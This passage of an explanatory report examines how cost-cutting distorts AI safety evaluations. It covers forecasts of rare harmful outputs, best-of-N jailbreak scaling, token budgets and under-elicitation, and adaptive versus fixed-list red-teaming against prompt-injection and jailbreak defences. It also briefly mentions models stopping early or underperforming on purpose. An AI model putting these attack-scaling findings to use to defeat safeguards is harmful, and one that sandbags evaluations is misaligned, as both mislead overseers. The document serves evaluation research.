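Another way to save trials is to measure a small sample and extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the risk of each query, meaning the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour when someone sends it once. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The forecast takes four steps:

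1. Estimate the risk *p* of every query in a test set of, for example, 1,000.
2. Convert each risk into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n* to forecast the highest risk among *n* queries.

The method assumes that if the highest risk among the queries is written as 10^−*k*, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies *k* by the same factor. Suppose the highest risk is one in 10,000 among 100 queries (*k* = 4) and one in 1,000 among 1,000 queries (*k* = 3). The factor is 0.75, so *k* should be 2.25 for 10,000 queries, a risk of about 0.6%, and about 1.7 for 100,000 queries, a risk of about 2%. Both forecasts are higher than the 0.1% risk of the most dangerous query the tester saw.

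Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, using up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The extreme-value forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. They were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, so some of the others must have missed by much more.

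Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a tester with access to the model's word probabilities can calculate in a single run. Angell and colleagues consider such hand-made proxies a limitation. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on sampled responses, in which the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest risk would exceed 50%.

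That version needed at least 100 responses per query. A test set of 1,000 queries would therefore need at least 100,000 responses, over three times the number of failure-free trials needed to rule out a one-in-10,000 failure rate. The method therefore saves the most money for developers and others with access to word probabilities. It also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, which may not hold if attackers adapt.

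### Forecasting success over many attempts

Attackers can keep trying until they succeed. In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts, and a 98% chance in 400. Likewise, a grader that wrongly labels 1% of harmless responses as harmful has about a 60% chance of producing at least one false alarm in 90 attempts.

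Some requests are easier to break than others, so a forecast needs more than the average success rate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested two defences on the same model, making 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. Only 0.2% of attempts succeeded against the first defence, compared with 4.4% against the second. Yet the attacks broke 12 requests under the first defence and 10 under the second. If every request had been equally easy to break, about 99 would have been broken under the second defence.

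Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the requests' chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. They make *n* attempts at each request, find the *α* and *β* that best fit the results, and forecast the attack success rate after a larger number of attempts, *N*:

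ASR(*N*) = 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

Here ASR(*n*) is the share of requests that have succeeded at least once in *n* attempts. If 60% have succeeded after 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3, the share that has not succeeded after 1,000 should be 40% × 0.1^0.3, or about 20%, which gives a forecast success rate of about 80%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three automated attackers, two target models and two graders. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The usual shortcut, which projects each request's observed rate forward, had an average error of 12.04 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible to break, although by the rule of three its true success rate could be as high as 3%.

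The method uses 15,900 attempts instead of 159,000 for each combination of attacker, model and grader. Testers could cut further, because using 80 of the requests raised the average error from about 1.7 points to 2.1, and using 40 raised it to 2.9.

The average error is small partly because most of the cases were easy to forecast. In eight of the 12 combinations, the true success rate after 1,000 attempts was above 90%, which left little room for an underestimate. The largest error was about 6 points, from a forecast of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which makes models look safer than they are.

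### Later doubts about these forecasts

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, questions the formula that Feng and colleagues use. In that formula, the share of unbroken requests follows a power law with a fixed exponent *α*, which sets the number that the share is divided by with each tenfold increase in attempts. Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests and found that the exponent kept rising, from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. If this holds generally, forecasts with a fixed exponent will tend to underestimate an attacker's eventual success, as most of Feng and colleagues' forecasts did.

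Biroli proposes a five-parameter formula that replaces the beta distribution with one that has fewer extremely hard requests, which allows the exponent to rise. When fitted to results from up to 100 attempts on two small models, the formula predicted the share of requests still unbroken after as many as 10,000 attempts. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta method. But on one of the models, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

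Small sets of requests can distort the curve in the other direction. Once attackers have broken almost every request in a set, the results depend on the hardest one, and the unbroken share starts to fall much faster. Biroli attributes this to the size of the set, since a larger one would probably include harder requests that take longer to break. Using fewer requests therefore harms long-range forecasts more than short-range ones.

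The choice of grader affects the measured rates even more. One automated grader labelled 4.4% of responses unsafe, and another labelled 0.3% of the same responses unsafe. When people checked samples of these labels without knowing which grader had produced them, they agreed with 14% of the first grader's and 79% of the second's. Biroli's formula extrapolated well with either grader, but it predicts the grader's labels, so it estimates harm poorly when those labels are often wrong.

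*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that evaluators report success rates both per attempt and over all attempts, along with how much the attempts differed and when the testers stopped. Others can then judge whether a forecast applies to their own case. Forecasting from 100 attempts to 1,000 has reasonable support if the attacker, grader and type of request stay the same. For forecasts to 10,000, testers should also make all 10,000 attempts on each request in a sample, to check whether the forecast holds.

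## Giving the tested model less computing effort

A tester can also save money within each trial by stopping the model sooner, usually with a lower token budget. A model that runs out of tokens gets the same score as one that can't do the task, so a cap that is too low can hide an ability that a user with a larger budget would find. Researchers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation" and failing to do so "under-elicitation."

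### Why the score depends on the budget

An agent repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to try next. Budgets for agents usually count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, and the model rereads its history at every step. Once that history reaches 100,000 tokens, a budget of 2.5 million tokens allows at most 25 more commands. A larger budget gives the agent more steps in which to explore, notice mistakes and try other approaches.

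A capability curve shows the model's score at each budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Until late 2025, limiting a model's computing budget made little difference, because most models got stuck early and extra budget rarely helped. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported in March 2026 that this had changed. UK AISI and the security firm Irregular ran some of their private hacking tasks with unusually high limits, 50 million tokens per attempt at UK AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. They solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

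Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In the institute's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. A developer who treated 20% as the danger level would clear the model after the smaller test but not after the larger one.

### The longest tasks fail first

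In July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The comparison covered 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend, and nobody has tested it in other fields.

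A fixed cap therefore lets a model finish its attempts at the short tasks but cuts it off on the long ones. One of the institute's simulated attacks on a company network, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token cap also changes estimates of how fast AI is advancing. UK AISI tracks the 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long an expert would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate for the most capable models from about 2 hours to about 14. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper under the larger cap. At that rate, a horizon that doubled every four months under the smaller cap would double every two and a half months under the larger one.

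The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change, because UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, put the longest task in the suite at 12 hours and only six tasks at eight hours or more.

### Results beyond hacking

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, published in June 2026, extended this work to seven benchmarks and 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six of the models attempted each task in five non-security benchmarks ten times. A model could submit multiple answers within an attempt, and in half of the attempts it received a score for each answer. When the model's history grew too long, a summary replaced the older parts so that the model could continue.

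The table shows two ways to use computing effort more effectively. The third column gives the average gain from raising the usual budget to the largest one tested. The last column gives the gain from splitting that largest budget across ten separate attempts and counting the task as solved if any of them succeeds.

| Benchmark | Usual and largest budgets (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Gain from splitting it ten ways (points) |
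|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million; 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000; 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million; 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million; 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000; 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

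Gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 tasks. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual budgets are already large. When UK AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On the narrow hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

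### One long attempt or several short ones

One long attempt lets an agent build on what it has learned, while several short ones protect against a bad start. Splitting the budget helps only if each attempt gets enough to make meaningful progress. Ten short attempts overtook one long attempt at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but at more than 23 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro.

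Newer models generally gained less from splitting their budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the most recent did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, even at the largest budget. However, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that once an agent's history had been summarised a few times, continuing improved its work no faster than repeatedly starting afresh and keeping the best result. Larger budgets therefore favoured running more sessions in parallel.

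Scoring a model on the best of ten attempts can overstate its practical ability when users can't tell which attempt worked. A hacker knows when a break-in has succeeded, but a patient given ten different medical answers may not know which to trust.

### Where a larger budget bought little

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. A cap at that level saves money and loses almost nothing, as long as the question is how well a model does in one attempt. The 28-point gain from splitting shows that the same models could often produce a better answer by starting again. (For that comparison, an answer counted as a success if it scored above the median.)

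*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) capped the money an agent could spend on each task in two security benchmarks. Cybench has 39 hacking challenges, while BOTS v1, which tests defensive work, has 31 questions about the records of two simulated attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 56% of the Cybench challenges for $0.80 or less each and 74% when allowed up to $2.10. On BOTS v1, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error.

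Kassianik and colleagues suggest that spending more on a hacking challenge lets the agent explore more and recover from false starts. In an investigation, the extra money often pays for more searches after the agent has missed the crucial record.

The contrast between attack and defence did not hold for every model. Spending more than $0.80 raised GPT-5.5's score by 6.9 points on the defensive benchmark but only 2.6 on the offensive one. BOTS v1 is also old and public, and three models earned at least half its points without looking at the records. If they remembered the answers from training, a larger budget had less room to raise their scores.

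### Whether the agent can check its own work

UK AISI suggests that extra computing effort helps most when an agent can check its own work. For example, an agent can run code it has written or see whether an attempted attack succeeded. A model giving medical advice has no patient to observe, so it may use more tokens without discovering that its answer is wrong.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested several ways of using the same number of tokens on 15 hard coding tasks. With separate attempts, the model solved 80% of tasks with 1,000 tokens and 78% with 5,000. An agent that revised its work in response to feedback solved 58% with 1,000 tokens and 93% with 5,000. With 20,000 tokens, all three methods that used feedback solved about 98% or more.

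*AutoDataBench* (2026) found a similar effect when agents wrote training tasks for another model. Raising the time limit from 45 minutes to three hours lifted one agent's score from 0.184 to 0.541. The tasks had to be the right difficulty, which the agent could achieve only by running the other model on its drafts and adjusting them.

On HealthBench, the larger budget added only about half a point, even though the model received a score after every answer in half of the attempts. A model can learn from a score that its answer fell short, but not what was missing, so the kind of feedback probably matters as much as whether there is any.

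### Finding the minimum informative budget

UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets at which a result reflects the model's limits rather than the tester's. The basic method is to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the tester reports the last score as a lower bound.

The June paper offers a rule for deciding when a curve is flat. It takes the gain from the last doubling of the budget and converts it to a rate per tenfold increase:

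growth = (score at the largest budget − score at half that budget) / log₁₀ 2

The paper treats a gain of less than 1 point from the last doubling as a plateau. A gain of 1 point per doubling is about 3.3 points per tenfold increase, since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.301.

In this invented example, two models make five attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks, and the developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60%:

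| Token budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million | 40.0% | 38.0% |
| 2.5 million | 47.0% | 46.0% |
| 5 million | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| 10 million | 54.8% | 62.0% |
| 20 million | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| 40 million | 55.0% | 78.0% |

With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the models look almost equal and neither appears to need extra safeguards. Doubling Model A's budget from 10 million to 20 million adds 0.2 points, a growth rate of 0.7 points per tenfold increase in budget, and the next doubling adds nothing. Its minimum informative budget is therefore about 10 million tokens. Model B crosses the safeguard threshold by 10 million, and at 40 million its score is still growing by about 27 points per tenfold increase, so the tester should report that score as "at least 78%".

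The tester can draw these curves from one set of runs at 40 million tokens, rather than six, by recording how many tokens each success took. METR (2026) cautions that the results may differ from those of separate runs at each budget, because an agent told it has a small token budget may work differently from the start.

A success rate that stays flat as the token budget grows can also mislead. Testing a model on The Last Ones with 5, 10 and then 20 million tokens would have shown no completed attacks, although some models could finish with more. Counting how many of the attack's 32 steps the model completed would have shown progress earlier. The time an expert needs can also indicate that a budget is too small, because a task that takes an expert 20 hours probably takes a model tens of millions of tokens.

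Sometimes the curve flattens because the agent stops early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents finished after spending less than half of their budget for model use, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, by researchers at METR, describes a test with a ten-hour limit on which several models stopped after two to four hours, even though longer runs tended to score higher. Testers can check how failed runs ended and prompt agents that stopped early to continue. A larger budget may not help if a model underperforms on purpose.

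A minimum informative budget also goes out of date, because a cap that was high enough for one model may be too low for its successor. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* likewise finds that the largest useful budget grows over time.

### The case for modest caps

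UK AISI used a cap of 2.5 million tokens to track progress, and acknowledged that this understated what models could do. Using the same cap for every model made results comparable over the years. The cap also kept the test hard enough to be useful. Without it, the newest models solved so many tasks that the institute could not calculate their time horizons.

Every model needs the same token limit for scores to be comparable, but that limit need not be low. A run with a high limit also provides the scores at lower limits, so a tester can compare new results with older ones and also measure performance above the old limit. If models then solve nearly every task, the test needs longer tasks. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low limit understates their improvement over older models.

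Cost is a stronger reason to limit computing effort on some tests than on others. At UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run on a narrow hacking task cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks used in the June paper would cost about $3,500 per model. A single run of a simulated attack on a whole network costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000, according to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026).

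Modest caps can also represent attackers with little money. Kassianik and colleagues argue that success at a fixed cost shows more about practical usefulness than success with a generous budget. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This usually falls as the budget increases, then rises as the agent spends money on runs that won't succeed.

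UK AISI suggests setting the budget near the point where the cost per success is lowest, but this can miss the most dangerous successes. For example, if ten attempts at $5 each produce two successes, each success costs $25. If raising the limit to $10 produces a third success and every attempt uses the full amount, the cost per success rises to about $33. An attacker who badly wants the third target may be willing to pay the extra money.

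Many attackers could afford the larger computing budgets in these tests and make repeated attempts, and as prices fall, poorer attackers may soon be able to afford such budgets too. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown calls for developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use of computing power. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories testing models to match the capabilities of potential misusers, and lists computing effort as one of the things to adjust.

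A tester who needs to save money can often run fewer repeat trials instead of reducing the computing budget for each trial. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate of the model's success rate is precise or stable enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it avoided 57 to 97% of the planned runs with little effect on the scores. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, since a single rare success may be what the test is meant to find.

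## Using cheaper attackers in red-teaming

Good attackers are expensive in red-teaming. Testers can save money by sending a fixed list of old attacks instead of adapting to the model, sending one message instead of holding a conversation, using a program instead of a person, or predicting an attack's result from a cheaper measurement instead of running it. Each of these methods can produce a low attack success rate for a model that a determined attacker would break.

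### A fixed list instead of an adaptive attacker

A fixed list contains attacks that worked on earlier models, and rerunning it on a new model costs very little. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, watches how the model responds and keeps changing the attack until it works or the budget runs out.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences. Some of the defences guard against jailbreaks, and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the adaptive attack they thought most likely to work, and most of the success rates were above 90%.

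Two of the defences, which change how the model's instructions are laid out, let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a standard list but more than 95% of adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% on the standard list to 96% with adaptive attacks. PIGuard performed better than the other filters tested but still let through 71% of adaptive attacks.

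Attackers also do better when they know how a defence works. Against a defence called MELON, the automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. Hiding the design of a defence from the red team therefore makes the test weaker.

The researchers also ran an online competition with over 500 participants, who together broke every scenario. This showed that every scenario had a flaw to find, so the fixed list, which broke none, had a sensitivity of zero. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants 100%. That comparison favours the contestants because hundreds of them shared the work.

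These rates do not predict how often real attackers will succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. They accept that filters still stop some unsophisticated attackers.

Adaptive attackers gain from what they learn as well as from extra attempts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) compared two automated attackers given the same number of queries to an OpenAI model. The attacker that built on earlier replies succeeded more often than the one that made independent attempts, especially when both had many queries.

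### Why a weak defence can pass

Developers often design a defence around known attacks, then test it on the same attacks or similar ones. Suppose 20 kinds of attack might work on a model, and public lists cover five of them. A developer trains the model until it blocks those five, and the attack success rate on the lists falls to 0%. If each of the other 15 kinds independently has a 20% chance of working, an attacker who tries them all has a 1 − 0.8^15, or about 96%, chance of succeeding. Making the lists ten times longer would not expose this weakness if the new prompts belonged to the same five kinds.

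Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They compare this with earlier research on image recognition, where training a model on ready-made attacks failed to protect it from new ones. Training gave meaningful protection only when researchers generated new attacks against the model as it learned.

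Where a list of attacks comes from also matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model.

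None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Attacks that had broken Opus worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Opus would therefore have scored perfectly on a test made up only of attacks that had broken Qwen, even though contestants had broken Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show the same problem in a model with much stronger defences. OpenAI had trained the model to resist attacks written by GPT-Red, an automated attacker that improves by practising against other models. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the competition, none succeeded, but when GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same type of scenario, just under 4% did. OpenAI had also kept several sets of especially hard or unfamiliar attacks out of training, and GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these, depending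 on the set.

Testing with only a fixed list of human attacks would have made the problem look solved. The 4% figure may be too low for other attackers, because GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red. On the other hand, OpenAI ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products.

### One message instead of a conversation

Many widely used safety benchmarks send a model one message and grade one reply, which researchers call single-turn testing. In multi-turn testing, the attacker can continue the conversation after a refusal.

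Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, used both kinds of test on 15 commercial models. They work for Cisco, which sells security products and so has an interest in showing that models need extra protection. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts. The multi-turn test made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations across all the models. The table gives the attack success rates for ten of them, with the single-turn figure for Claude Opus 4.6 taken from SC Media:

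| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The models ranked very differently on single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models but the fourth-highest single-turn rate, and the other two Nova models also did worse on single-turn attacks. For the ten models in the table, the rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.47. A developer that required a single-turn rate below 5% would approve GPT-5.4, although about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks on it succeeded.

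The two tests differ in more than the number of messages. Conley and Chang used separate sets of attacks, sorted them into different categories, and did not match each single-turn prompt with a conversation that pursued the same request. The gap between any one model's two results therefore reflects both the effect of the conversation and the effect of using different attacks.

Harder material in one test would tend to push every model's rate in the same direction, so it cannot easily explain why some rates rose and others fell. Differences in subject could explain this if models have different weak subjects. The study is good evidence that a single-turn test cannot replace a multi-turn one, but it does not isolate the effect of the extra messages.

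The two success rates are also measured differently. The single-turn rate is the share of prompts that worked, while the multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that worked, with roughly five attacks in each conversation. The share of conversations with at least one success could therefore be higher than the multi-turn rate in the table. Attacks in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent, and each model had only about 97 conversations, so the 1-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 could easily be chance. Gemini's 55-point rise is too large to be explained that way.

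Longer conversations also give an attacker more opportunities. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a higher multi-turn success rate may come from a larger search budget rather than a better attack. A fairer comparison would use the same requests and give the single-turn attacker as many attempts as the multi-turn attacker has messages.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, found multi-turn attack success rates two to ten times the single-turn rates. The Nova results show that a tester cannot estimate the multi-turn rate by multiplying the single-turn rate by a standard factor.

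A model's settings can matter as much as the type of test. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. Testing only one setting saves money, but the result may not apply to the setting customers use.

### A program instead of a person

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free site with AI hacking challenges. Across 30 challenges, users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

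Much of this gap may reflect who chose to automate. Only about 5% of users did, and people who can write an attack script are probably more skilled and determined than the typical user, who made 18 attempts. The labels also depended partly on persistence. The researchers first classed sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who gave up after three tries would count as a manual failure.

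In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the user had also worked by hand. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones. In both groups, a person had chosen the challenge and set up the program. The study therefore compares people who used automation with people who did not, and cannot show what happens without a person. *GreyZone* (2026) lists Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and carried out the study, among the providers of automated red-teaming.

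In a more direct comparison in 2026, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI took the scenarios from the prompt-injection competition, removed the contestants' attacks and had AI models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, did about as well as the contestants even when it could not test its attacks on the target first, and better when it could. GPT-Red, which OpenAI had trained specifically to attack, did far better than the contestants.

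OpenAI and the 2025 competition measured human success differently, which may partly explain why their results seem to conflict. In the competition, people broke every scenario and the automated attack did not, but Nasr and colleagues were testing whether the contestants as a group could succeed. OpenAI compared average success rates, which weaker contestants can pull down. GPT-Red also had far more training than the competition's automated attacker.

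An average success rate can hide what the best attackers contribute. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked on several models and scenarios with only small changes, and four of the five each came from a single contestant. A tester who hires fewer or less experienced attackers could miss such templates with little change in the average success rate.

OpenAI acknowledges that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) makes this the main argument for keeping human red-teamers. Programs search a given list of harms more thoroughly than people do, but they do not notice that the list is incomplete. Gaikwad suggests scoring attackers separately on how well they search the list and how quickly they add new harms to it.

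To illustrate the problem, Gaikwad sent 75 harmful requests to a small open model in English and in machine translations into five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English but gave 35 (9.3%) in the 375 translated trials. The evidence is limited, because a program graded the answers and the 375 trials repeated the same 75 requests. Still, once a person had thought of checking other languages, automation let the whole test run in about two hours on a laptop.

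Strong automated attackers can take a lot of computing power to train. Training GPT-Red took about as much as the reinforcement learning stage (training by trial and reward) of a recent GPT-5 model. But a less specialised attacker can miss the harder flaws. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the hard ones.

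Human attackers can also cost less than people assume. The prompt-injection competition had a prize fund of $40,000 and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or about $4.60 in prizes for each. That figure excludes the organisers' time and the cost of running the models.

### A cheap predictor instead of the attack

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tried to predict the result of a large automated attack without running it. The full attack combined six existing methods, which together produced 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. An attack on a request counted as successful if any of the 727 prompts worked. They ran the full attack on 33 open models, most of them small, making over seven million attempts in total.

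The simplest predictor involved sending each harmful request once, without an attack. Its ranking of models from different families had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from the full attack. Another predictor, which needs access to a model's internals, was better at estimating the size of the differences between models, with a best linear correlation of 0.87.

The full attack took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on a high-end chip, or about 144 hours for all 300 requests. Sending the plain requests took only about one second each, or five minutes in total, and the predictor that uses the model's internals took about 25 minutes.

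A good ranking can show a developer which version of a model is probably safest, but not how vulnerable that version is or whether it is safe enough. Plain requests generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except against models that the full attack broke almost every time. Among versions of one Llama model, several had success rates close to zero for plain requests, and the linear correlation with the full attack's success rate was only 0.62.

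The method also gets harder to use as models improve. If plain requests almost never work, many models will tie at zero on a small test. Beyer and colleagues recommend more than 50 requests and expect safer models to need more. They did not test the much larger models that leading companies sell.

A more basic weakness is that the full attack was itself a set of general methods, not tailored to each defence, so a predictor can match its results and still miss what a stronger attacker would find. Beyer and colleagues used their predictors to track the progress of circuit-breaker training, which aims to stop a model from producing harmful answers. The predictions broadly matched the full attack's results on how well the training worked. But when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attack to the Circuit Breakers defence, they succeeded 100% of the time.

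### Why attack success rates often cannot be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that judging a cheaper attacker by comparing its success rate with a published figure for a stronger one makes sense only if both rates estimate the same thing and measure it accurately.

One study reported 89% success for its own attack method and 31% for a rival. It collected 392 responses to each request with its own method and used the one that looked most harmful, but collected only one response per request with the rival. With 392 tries, even a rare harmful response is likely to turn up.

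Repetition can make a simple attack look as effective as a sophisticated one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model and collected 50 responses to each. For 83% of the requests, the grader counted at least one response as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study reached 88% on the same model, though with a different grader.

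Published results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much the choice of measure matters:

| What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Attempts by contestants | 0.5% |
| Cisco's single-turn prompts | 2.2% |
| Attacks on the fixed list from the competition | 2.5% |
| Cisco's multi-turn attacks | 11.2% |
| Competition scenarios broken at least once | 35.1% |

All five figures could be correct. The fixed-list rate is higher than the contestants' rate because the list contains only attacks that had already worked on some model. The last figure is the highest because one success among many attempts is enough to break a scenario. The meaning of "attempt" also varies. *GreyZone* found that some automated services count each input as an attempt, while others count a whole series of exchanges as one.

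The requests used in red-teaming may not measure what the tester intends. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's rules. Grading errors can distort the results further. In one of their examples, attackers succeed equally often against two models, but the grader's mistakes produce measured success rates of 46% and 60%.

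### Regression checks and claims of robustness

A regression check tests whether an update has made a model worse than its previous version. Cheap attackers work well here because the tester can keep the requests, number of attempts, settings and grader the same each time, so attack success rates can be compared between versions. Fixed lists of attacks can show whether an old weakness has returned, and cheap predictors can help to choose between versions during training. Single-turn tests are also useful for regression checks, though they don't measure multi-turn safety.

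The best list for a regression check includes attacks that have broken the developer's own models, since attacks from weaker models may never work. The tester should run each attack several times. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, at least half worked again, but many did not. If an attack works half the time, five independent runs will miss the weakness only about 3% of the time. Lists also go out of date, so the competition's organisers plan to update theirs every quarter.

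A claim of robustness covers attacks nobody has tried yet, so a low success rate from a fixed list, a single-turn test or a cheap predictor cannot support it. A low rate from automated attacks alone is also not enough, since Nasr and colleagues regard resisting them as necessary but not sufficient. A developer making the claim needs adaptive attackers who know how the defence works, can attack over several turns and test the settings customers will use.

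Developers can still save money by using programs to search for known harms, which frees skilled people to look for new ones, including in other languages. Cheap attackers are also useful at the start, because any genuine success proves that a flaw exists. The developer should publish how many attempts the attackers made and how much they spent, so that others can judge how hard they tried.

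## Giving auditors less access and less time

In tests of the MELON defence, an attacker that knew how the defence worked succeeded far more often than one that did not. Auditors' findings also depend on how much the developer shows them. Wider access takes staff time and raises the risk that a model or trade secret will leak, and a long audit can delay a release. Developers can avoid much of this work, risk and delay by showing auditors less or giving them less time.

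### Levels of access

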